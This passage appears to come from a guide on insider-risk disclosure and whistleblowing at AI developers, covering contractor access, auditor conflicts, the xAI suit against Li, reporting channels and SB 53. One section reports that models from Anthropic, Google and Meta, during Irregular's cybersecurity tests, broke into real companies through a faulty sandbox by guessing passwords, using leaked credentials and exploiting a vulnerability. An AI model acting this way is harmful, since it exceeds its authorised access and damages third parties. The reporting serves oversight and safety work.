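Disclosure forms usually cover jobs and money, but access can also be worth declaring. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep accurate, current records of credentials and permissions, and to avoid credentials that never expire. These records easily become inaccurate for contractors, because the vendor decides when someone leaves a project while the developer manages the account. The contractor may notice the error first.

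No general law sets deadlines for such reports. The table suggests some, based on how much harm the access could do in the meantime.

| What the person notices | Whom to tell | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A permission left over from an old project | The manager and whoever administers the system | By the next working day |
| A shared account | The developer's security team | Within a week; the same day if someone who has left knows the password |
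| Wider access than the task needs | The project lead and whoever administers the system | Before using it; at once if it reaches weights, models without guardrails or administrator rights |
| A route to a model that the person has no approval to use | The developer's security team and the vendor | At once |
| An offer of work from a competing developer | The named contact at each developer, and the vendor | Before accepting |

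The main problem with shared accounts is that they make it hard to prove who did what. If five testers use one login and one of them asks a model for a working exploit, nobody can tell from the log which one it was, and all five are under suspicion. They also have to share the password, which may spread further than any of them knows.

Someone who finds excess access should stop, note what she saw and report it. She should not open more folders to find out how far the access goes. Even if she means to help, the log will look the same as a thief's, and, as in the Sullivan case, later approval may not help. The developer should thank her and fix the permission, because if contractors lose placements after making such reports, others will stop making them.

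Working for two competing developers is common in specialised fields such as security testing, where few firms have the skills. Testers need to declare it because one who learns how an unreleased model fails could unintentionally carry that knowledge to the other developer. If the first client's name is confidential, the tester can tell the second client that he works for "another developer of advanced models" and ask the first for permission to say more. The two clients will usually accept separate accounts, machines and teams. If the same person would see both companies' unreleased results, he may have to choose one client.

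### The tests run by Irregular

A firm that tests models for several developers can also expose all of them to the same mistake. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, ran cybersecurity tests in which models attacked the simulated systems of fictional companies. The simulations were not supposed to have internet access, but a faulty set-up left some connected, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies.

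In one Google test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password to that company's service. In two other tests, it found login details in public repositories and used them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's model exploited a security vulnerability in another company. Irregular said the Meta incident was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model itself had not escaped the test environment.

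The table shows who told whom, as far as the companies and press reports state it.

| Developer | Date of the tests | How the news travelled | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July and told Irregular and affected organisations on 27 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular told Meta | 5 August, when Meta confirmed a press report |
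| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told Google in late July; Google made sure that the three companies knew | 18 September, when Google confirmed a press report |

The Anthropic dates come from Hamit (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The developer told the contractor about the incidents, whereas most incident clauses assume that the contractor will tell the developer. Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic halted its tests on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. When it published its statement, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations.

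Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a Guardian report, places Irregular's report to Google after the Hugging Face break-in came to light. None of the companies has confirmed that Anthropic's message of 27 July led Irregular to check its other clients' tests. The dates fit, but Irregular was already running its own investigation in parallel with Anthropic's.

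Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until extra monitoring revealed it, according to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The accounts cited here do not give the day on which Irregular discovered the Google and Meta incidents, so it may have told both developers within hours, or it may have waited. The delay of about two months or more between Google's tests and Irregular's report is therefore not evidence that Irregular hid anything.

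The Irregular case shows the weakness of a clause that only sets a deadline after discovery. Irregular could have complied with a contract that required notice within an hour, because the hour would not have begun until it discovered the problem. The evidence was probably in the records all along. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, and press reports say it did so after recognising that the companies were real. Anyone who read those transcripts in May could have asked why a model with no internet connection had found a real company.

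People can't read every transcript, though. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had gone wrong. A wider review of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). A testing contract therefore needs to require, in addition to reporting, an automated search of the transcripts after each batch of tests and a check before the tests begin that the machines cannot reach the internet. Anthropic has said it will check partners' infrastructure more rigorously, and Irregular is writing a paper on containment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

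The contract should also specify who warns a company when a model has entered its systems. Google says it made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. It also notified authorities. It did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal reported the incidents, and argued that it had no need to because its safeguards had worked. Anthropic publicly disclosed its own incidents within a week of finding them. People can reasonably disagree about whether Google owed the public an announcement, but the affected companies have a much stronger claim to a prompt warning. Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

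If a tester has several clients, its confidentiality agreement with each developer must let it warn the others about a shared fault without naming that developer. Otherwise, the tester may have to choose between breaking a contract and leaving other clients exposed.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors have a further conflict to declare. A developer worries that a contractor will leak or steal. People who rely on an audit also worry that the auditor will be too kind to the company that pays for it. Someone who assesses a developer's safety work should therefore tell her own organisation about:

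- shares or options in the developer or its competitors;
- other paid work for the developer, especially on the system she will assess;
- funding that the developer gives to her organisation;
- job talks with the developer;
- close personal relationships with people whose work she will judge.

Her organisation can remove her from the audit or attach conditions. It should also tell the audit's readers about any remaining conflict so they can decide how much weight to give the audit.

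California's governor signed AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, in September 2026. The 2025 version required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct by enrolled auditors. The bill may have changed before it was signed, so auditors should check the enacted text for their exact duties.

Job talks are a good test of a conflict rule, because AI developers hire from the small group of people who can evaluate their models. To deal with the same problem in financial auditing, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. An AI evaluator who is considering an offer from a developer should declare it when the talks become serious and step back from the assessment until the talks end. If she waits until she has accepted,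 readers may doubt everything she wrote while the offer was open.

Embedded evaluators are harder to classify because they work inside the developer for an outside organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to host them. These evaluators may see unreleased models, internal discussions and test results, so they are insiders, and the developer has the same reason to ask about their foreign funding or second jobs as it has with its own researchers. But the developer should not be the only one to judge the answers, because it could use a minor conflict as an excuse to remove an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

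An outside tester could declare everything to her own organisation, which would pass on to the developer whatever bears on security. The two organisations would then need an agreed way to settle disputes over whether she stays. They should also agree in advance what she may report outside the developer without its permission, because she is hardly independent if she must ask the developer before telling her own employer about a serious danger.

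An evaluator whose salary comes from the developer, even through an intermediary, has a conflict of interest that disclosure cannot remove. The developer has less power to punish an unfavorable report if it pays years in advance or contributes to a pool with other companies.

### What leavers must return and declare

People can still have access after their job ends. A developer's personnel staff normally know at once when one of its own employees resigns, but only the vendor may know when a contractor moves to another project. The contract should therefore require the vendor to tell the developer on or before the contractor's last day.

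The suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against Xuechen Li shows what departure clauses look like and what they can't do. Li joined as one of its first 20 or so engineers in February 2024 and worked on its model, Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), his agreement required him, on leaving, to:

1. return all confidential material, with any copies;
2. give the company a usable copy of anything on his personal devices or accounts, then permanently delete it;
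3. give the company reasonable access to those systems to check the deletion;
4. hand over the passwords needed to reach company material;
5. sign a termination certificate if asked.

The certificate confirmed that he had searched for company documents and returned them. It also repeated his duty to keep confidential information secret, which continued after he left.

xAI alleges that Li copied files from his work laptop to a personal system on 25 July 2025, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI due to start on 19 August. He signed the certificate on 1 August. On 11 August, xAI found the copying in a routine review of security logs and demanded the files back. The company says that Li admitted the theft, in writing and in meetings with his lawyer present, but gave incomplete access to his accounts. It sued him on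 28 August for breach of contract, trade-secret theft, fraud and violation of a state computer-access law.

The certificate did not stop or reveal the alleged theft, though it gave xAI a signed statement to use in its fraud claim. An employer that reviews a leaver's recent downloads before their last day has a better chance of recovering the files than one that waits for a form.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had three business days to surrender his devices and accounts, return physical material and list every place where he had kept confidential information. The order also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its information.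 Because the ban lasted only until that confirmation, it was narrower than an agreement never to work for a competitor, which California law would normally void.

Li's lawyer worried that obeying parts of the order could incriminate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The judge let Li identify the parts he refused to obey for that reason and asked both sides for arguments. A leaver who realises that he has kept something serious should see his own lawyer before he writes a statement. He should not quietly delete the files, because deletion can look like concealment. Li's agreement also required him to give the company a copy before deleting anything, and the court's order forbade him to destroy anything relevant.

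The order was temporary, and a judge can grant one without deciding whether the defendant is liable. The accounts cited here report no final judgment in the case against Li and no criminal conviction. In June 2026 Judge Lin again dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported. She called it routine for an employer to ask a candidate about past projects. A leaver can answer such questions in general terms, but the duty of confidentiality still covers the details.

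A leaver usually has to name the next employer only if a contract requires it. The breaches that xAI lists, for example, concern its files, not a failure to mention OpenAI. A developer can still fairly ask, because it may want to end access at once for someone joining a competitor. It can ask a narrow question, such as "Will you be working on AI models for another organisation, and from what date?" Someone with no contractual duty to answer may decline, and the developer can then end access early as a precaution. A false answer is worse than not answering, because it could support a claim of fraud.

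On xAI's account, Li copied the files before he resigned, so a question at his exit interview would have come too late to prevent the copying. A rule requiring staff to report when they accept a competitor's job offer might have alerted xAI in time, depending on when he accepted. The same rule should apply to contractors and embedded evaluators, who should tell both the developer and the company that pays them.

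## Reporting a colleague or known misuse inside the company

Someone who reports a colleague rarely knows the whole story, so she should describe what she saw and leave the conclusion to people who can check it.

Prosecutors say a Google employee scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him while he was in China. If a colleague had noticed the employee tapping two badges at the door, she would have known nothing about Ding's start-up, but a two-line note with the time, the door and the employee's name would have let the security team compare the entry log with Ding's travel.

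### What to write down and what to leave alone

A useful note, written the same day, contains:

- the date, time and place, or the system and account involved;
- what the reporter saw or heard herself;
- anything other people told her, marked as second-hand;
- who else was there, and where a log or camera recording might exist;
- why it seemed unusual, and any innocent explanation she can think of.

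The last item protects the colleague. An engineer who moves a huge file at midnight may be preparing a test that starts at six.

The reporter should not collect proof herself. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) counts taking documents outside the company's systems as theft, unless the law protects the person who does it. She can tell the security team where the file is so that they can preserve it. She also shouldn't open the colleague's folders or ask him to explain himself. Her questions will warn him if he is stealing, and if he is innocent, she has accused him without any power to clear him. If she finds what looks like a hidden recorder, she should leave it where it is and call security from another room.

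If files are leaving the company as she watches, or someone has threatened violence, she should phone security or the emergency services first and write the note afterwards.

### Which channel to use

Most large employers offer several places to report.

| Recipient | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Small or ambiguous matters, such as a shared login | May be close to the person, or may have approved the conduct |
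| Security team | Copied files, strange logins, hidden devices, approaches by outsiders | Has less to offer when the complaint is about a management decision |
| Legal or compliance | Undeclared outside jobs, broken rules or laws | Acts for the company and not for the reporter |
| Anonymous line | Cases where the reporter fears reprisals or a senior person is involved | A vague report is hard to investigate, and a detailed one can reveal who wrote it |
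| Board or a board committee | Conduct by the chief executive, or a grave risk that managers have refused to address | Meets rarely and depends on managers for many of its facts |

If the person who usually receives reports is implicated, the report should go to someone who doesn't work for that person. For example, a complaint about the head of security can go to the legal team, and one about the chief executive should go to the board.

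People whose job is to find problems may also struggle to be recognized as whistleblowers. If a tester writes in a routine memo that a model's safeguards are weak, her employer may later argue that she was "merely doing her job." AIWI, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, warns of this argument in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) and asks legislators to rule it out. The tester can lower the risk by sending a separate message that names the policy she is reporting under, although naming it doesn't guarantee legal protection.

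A reporter who hears nothing can't assume that nobody has acted. Investigators often can't discuss a case without being unfair to the person under investigation, so the reporter may never learn the outcome. When she files the report, she should ask when to expect a reply. If that date passes without one, she can resend the original note and briefly ask about its status, then take it one level higher. If the conduct happens again, she should file a new report at once, since the second incident may persuade someone to look. She can also go to a public authority, which a later section covers.

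### What the developers' policies provide

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers about their reporting systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered most of the questions. The table combines their answers, from the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), with what each company has made public. Nobody has independently checked the answers.

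| Developer | What the public can read | Concerns the policy covers | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full policy | Breaches of law or of the company's safety framework; other credible safety concerns; pressure to suppress concerns | Yes, with technical protection |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety commitments, published in December 2025 | The same as OpenAI, plus misleading statements to regulators or the public | Yes, with technical protection |
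| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; internal policies are private | The same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical protection |
| xAI | No policy | Breaches of law | Yes, but with no specified technical measures |

Meta's code of conduct links to an online reporting line and refers to a whistleblower policy that the public can't access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The same review found no public policy at DeepSeek. Under Alibaba's code, employees are to report violations to the company's compliance officer.

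OpenAI's policy is the most detailed public example. It applies to employees, interns, agents and the "extended workforce" (contractors and agency staff). Its list of misconduct includes improper access to systems, removal of internal information and undisclosed outside activities, which covers nearly everything a colleague would report about insider risk.

OpenAI is less clear about whether it requires such reports. It "asks" staff to raise possible misconduct, but a page later says "We expect you to tell us" about conduct that might break its policies. For safety concerns it uses softer words such as "encouraged". Its managers must pass reports on promptly. The main text sets no penalty for an ordinary employee who stays silent, so a compliance officer who wants an enforceable duty would need plainer wording, such as "You must report suspected copying of model weights to security immediately."

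A footnote in the policy tells the extended workforce to report first to their own employer if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The agency worker in the previous section, whose login opened a model she had never heard of, could easily read this as an instruction to tell only her account manager. Google's code applies its reporting channels and its ban on retaliation to both employees and the extended workforce. Anthropic's coverage of contractors and research partners is less clear. AIWI lists the exact scope of that coverage among the points it wanted to clarify with the company before judging the policy.

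OpenAI has run its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, around the clock since April 2024. Investigators can use it to ask an anonymous reporter questions, and the company says it has no access to data that would identify her. The content of her report could still reveal who she is. If it describes an event where only she, the colleague she is reporting and one other person were in the room, the colleague will know that one of the other two made the report.

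In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no set times for acknowledging or resolving reports. Under its January 2026 policy, it aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. Neither deadline applies to safety concerns. xAI reported no deadlines. Google DeepMind appears to have claimed the most complete timetable in the survey, with an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company misses these dates, the reporter may take the report above the investigators or to a regulator.

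Direct access to directors varies too. OpenAI told the institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, but the example recipients in its January 2026 policy are all in the company's management. Under that policy, the compliance team can report serious misconduct to the board's audit committee and safety concerns to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In its survey answers, xAI named managers, lawyers, personnel staff and public authorities, but no director. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in 2024 promised a route to board members for complaints about the officer who runs that policy. Without such a route, a complaint may go to the person it accuses.

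These policies may have little force, though a statute may still protect an employee who relies on them. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company says so, and that American employment contracts commonly let the employer dismiss staff at will.

### The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to run a reasonable internal process through which "covered employees" can report anonymously. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer is large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with a very large amount of computing power.

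A covered employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

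After she reports, the developer must do two things:

1. It must update her every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
2. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share that report with the person she accused.

A reporter who receives the same empty monthly update three times has dated evidence that the company did little, and she can take that to an authority. The quarterly rule also helps her, because directors who have seen a warning can't later claim that no one told them.

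The SB 53 channel is a poor fit for some reports about colleagues. A colleague's undeclared consultancy, for example, is neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of the transparency rules. An employee who learns that a colleague has copied weights should tell the security team, which can cut off the colleague's access within minutes. The SB 53 channel becomes useful if the security team ignores the report. If the developer promised in its published safety framework to investigate suspected theft and doesn't do so, that failure may itself break the law.

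Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but thinly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity leak, and have no claim under the statute. Careful notes help because they record why she believed what she did.

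The term "covered employee" is also unclear. The institute thinks it could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. It thinks the law most likely lets all employees use the channel to report violations of law, but California's whistleblower statutes leave out most contractors. Outside evaluators lost their protection late in the bill's passage. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, note that a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from taking a concern even to the developer's own board.

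OpenAI's January 2026 policy lists the California Attorney General's hotline as an outside option for SB 53 matters. For safety concerns raised inside the company, it says only that the compliance team will follow up and tell the reporter when the review has ended. A covered employee at OpenAI should specifically ask for monthly updates, because SB 53 entitles her to them regardless of the policy.

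### Where peer reporting is compulsory

US federal rules require staff at nuclear power plants and at laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to report themselves and one another. These rules go further than any AI developer's public policy.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 73.56, requires everyone who may enter the protected parts of a nuclear plant without an escort to take part in a "behavioural observation programme". They train before they get access and repeat the training about once a year. They must report questionable behaviour by others that could threaten the plant's safety or security. They can report it to a supervisor, another designated manager or the "reviewing official", who decides on access. A supervisor who receives a report must pass it on promptly. The reviewing official then reassesses the reported person's access and withdraws it if there is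 reason to doubt that the person is trustworthy and reliable.

The same rule requires workers to promptly disclose their own arrests, criminal charges, and any other legal action that could lead to jail or requires a court appearance, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets. The reviewing official must reconsider the worker's access on the day the report arrives. These were the terms in early 2025. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to revise its regulations, so a plant's compliance staff should check the current text.

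The pathogen rule, 42 CFR 73.11, takes a different approach. It names events more than behaviour. People approved to handle listed pathogens and toxins must immediately tell the laboratory's "responsible official" about:

- lost or compromised keys, passwords or combinations;
- suspicious people or activities;
- loss, theft or release of a pathogen or toxin;
- signs that someone has altered the inventory or the records of use.

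Laboratories with the highest-risk group, which includes the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, must also have procedures for staff to report anything about themselves or their peers that could affect a person's ability to work safely or keep the material secure. The regulation leaves each laboratory to write the detailed list of what to report.

The list of events would apply to an AI developer almost unchanged. A lost hardware token is much like a lost key, and a deleted access log much like an altered inventory. But copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a developer can't discover the theft by counting, as a laboratory can with stolen vials. It therefore depends more than a laboratory does on logs and on colleagues who notice something odd.

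Two features of the nuclear rule also seem worth copying. The duty comes with access, so it covers contractors and employees equally, and the person who receives a report must act on it. Most developers' policies explain how staff should report in far more detail than what the recipient must then decide.

The rest of the nuclear model transfers poorly to AI companies. Nuclear workers accept a background investigation and close supervision as a condition of working at a site where a mistake could be a public disaster. "Questionable behaviour" is also fairly well defined in a control room with written procedures, but much less so in a research office where people work odd hours and from home. Arrests are a weak candidate for required reporting because California limits what employers may ask about them. The laboratory's short list of events is the better model for most AI staff, and the wider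 duty should apply only to the few people who can copy weights or switch off safeguards.

### How often people report, and why they don't

A legal duty doesn't by itself make people report. Much of the best-known evidence comes from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department unit that studied staff with security clearances, who already had such a duty. In 2003 its researchers Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies reported on interviews with 45 security managers and other managers at 20 federal agencies, and on focus groups of supervisors and workers. Many participants were willing to report conduct with an obvious link to national security, but not personal matters, such as a colleague's drinking or debts, whose connection to security they couldn't see.

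The study relied on what people said they would do, so it is better evidence of why they are reluctant to report than of how reluctant they are. To reduce this reluctance, PERSEREC proposed in 2005 a short list of reportable behaviours plainly connected to espionage or serious security breaches. SEAD 3, issued twelve years later, still covers colleagues' debts, drinking and mental health, the kinds of matters people had been least willing to report.

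In 2004 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 23 incidents in which insiders at banks and other financial firms had misused computer systems. In 85% of the incidents, someone else knew at least part of what was going on, but those people were mostly accomplices or others who stood to gain. Co-workers knew in only 22%, so even perfect peer reporting would have missed most of the incidents. The sample is small, old and limited to cases that came to light.

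The research on AI companies is thinner. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading developers, and its *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know or understand their employers' reporting systems. One wrote in AIWI's anonymous survey that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection and gives no sample size, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the results show that some workers fear consequences but not how many do.

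The fear has some basis. Research cited by AIWI found that people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But they would account for most cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky, because most people try their employer first. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 annual report, about three-quarters of its whistleblower award recipients had done so.

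Employers have a reason to want internal reports. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million such reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies linked more reports to fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This correlation doesn't establish that reporting caused the difference, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws.

### The security warnings at OpenAI

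According to several accounts, OpenAI staff did report their concerns but doubted the company's response. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV described security concerns that began before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken these concerns to top executives and the board. Some employees came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

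In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model, he shared the memo with some directors. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. It dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He has said the memo was a large part of the reason, but the company has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

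The workers' complaints were specific enough to check. They said that:

- OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, the reason for the wide access described in the first section;
- the company stored much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack;
- employees often altered internal tools, including the enclosed environments for testing new models, and nobody regularly reviewed those tools for security.

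OpenAI disputes part of this. It says that its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights and not all of its code. It also says that it now reviews internal tools regularly, under a security chief who joined in October 2024. A spokesperson said that recent actions show the security programme "doing its job".

Some later events support the people who complained. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival's model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, the firm says, reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk. The following month, according to one of the sources, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, which suggests the problem was not minor. In November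 OpenAI announced plans for another internal "security sprint".

The directors may not have ignored what they heard. The accounts come mostly from unnamed people who were unhappy with the answer, and the board's deliberations are private. Managers may also have weighed the warnings and decided to accept the risk, since tighter controls slow research. But an employee can't tell a considered refusal from neglect unless someone tells her the decision and the reasons. A simple written reply that named the person who accepted the risk and set a date to review it would have taken OpenAI little effort and might have kept more of its staff on its side.

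### The Tumbler Ridge account

Staff also learn of misuse by customers. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the mass shooting suspect's account in June 2025, after she described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Some thought the messages pointed to a real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the company's standard for reporting, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting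 suspect months ago*. Leaders decided not to report it. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

How far OpenAI's leaders overruled their staff is disputed. In lawsuits filed in September 2026, teachers, students and a principal allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. They say the decision was up to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province makes a similar claim about a rejected recommendation in its own suit. The accounts cited here report no court finding on this. Sam Altman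 has apologised to the town because the company did not alert the police.

OpenAI did change its referral rules. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, gave the main differences:

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for telling the police | Credible and imminent planning | Still a credible and imminent risk, but staff can find one even if the user hasn't discussed a target, means and timing |
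| Difficult cases | Human reviewers | Reviewers with help from mental health and behavioural experts |
| Contact with Canadian police | No direct contact point | A promise to set one up |
| This account | Banned, with no referral | OpenAI would refer it |

O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, which would put them before the attack. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes and got no answer. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that in March the minister said the company would apply the new standards to past cases as well, which OpenAI did not specifically confirm. In late April OpenAI still said publicly that it notifies police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (NPR, 2026). So the main change was in how staff apply the test. A looser test also sends the police to more people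 who would never have hurt anyone.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well the original review worked. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In November OpenAI also asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

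None of the published changes gives a dissenting reviewer a new way to contest a refusal. The Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI revised a month before the attack, counts the potential for misuse as a safety concern, so she could take the case to the compliance team. That team would ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, but it has no deadline, and OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation. That may be reasonable for a dispute over a product launch, but a warning about a possible shooting has to be handled in less than a month. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes an emergency alert system for staff who learn of harmful uses of its services, which is closer to what such a case needs.

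A reviewer who disagrees with a decision about a threat to life should be able to appeal to someone who wasn't part of it, get an answer with written reasons within hours, and reopen the case if the facts change. Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public. If OpenAI's systems had linked the two accounts, the reviewers who had wanted to call the police could have taken this new fact to the people who had turned them down.

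## Reporting to a government authority

Very few people at an AI developer have to report what they know to a government. Those who do are mainly clearance holders, agents of foreign governments and people in the few states that punish people for not reporting a felony, all covered in earlier sections. Everyone else may choose whether to report. Whether the law protects someone who reports depends on where she works, whether she is an employee, what she believes has happened and which office she tells.

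### Who can report under SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only reports of a violation of the law. A large developer violates SB 53 if it misleads the public about its safety framework or doesn't follow it, so any of its employees in California may report that to a government agency. SB 53 also protects reports of a grave danger that breaks no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

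AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives four kinds of critical safety incident for this purpose:

- someone accesses, alters or takes model weights without authority, and death, injury or property loss follows;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

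A researcher who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons clearly fits the definition. A security engineer who guards the weights also has a good claim, because her job is to prevent the first incident on the list. A product engineer who sees alarming test results probably doesn't fit, since the definition depends on her responsibilities and not on what she knows. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording is broad enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

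Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to them once a year. An employee who has personally received the annual notice can use it as evidence that her employer considers her covered, and it is much stronger evidence than a poster that everyone can see.

The law also applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as such companies from public information. The list has probably grown since, but an employee of a smaller developer should check whether her company is covered before relying on SB 53.

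### Where contractors stand

SB 53 uses the word "employee" throughout and doesn't extend it to contractors. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, lists contractors, consultants and external auditors among the people the law leaves out. But Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that it covers some contractors.

That argument has some support in the Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower section. The code presumes that anyone who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring company proves all of the following:

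1. The worker is free from the company's control and direction.
2. The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
3. The worker has an independent business doing the same kind of work.

An AI developer would struggle to prove that testing AI models is outside its usual business, so a freelance tester who works full-time under one of its managers may be its employee, even if her contract says otherwise. She would still have to show that she is responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The code also exempts some professional services and contracts between businesses, so a tester with her own company and several clients has a much weaker claim.

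SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't bind a vendor or staffing agency, which isn't a frontier developer. But section 1102.5 applies to the vendor, and it protects an employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of the law, even if the vendor didn't commit it. The section doesn't clearly stop the developer from asking the vendor to replace her.

### What a covered employee must believe

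To be protected from retaliation, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as the facts she had would have led a reasonable person to the same belief.

Besides meeting the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of these things:

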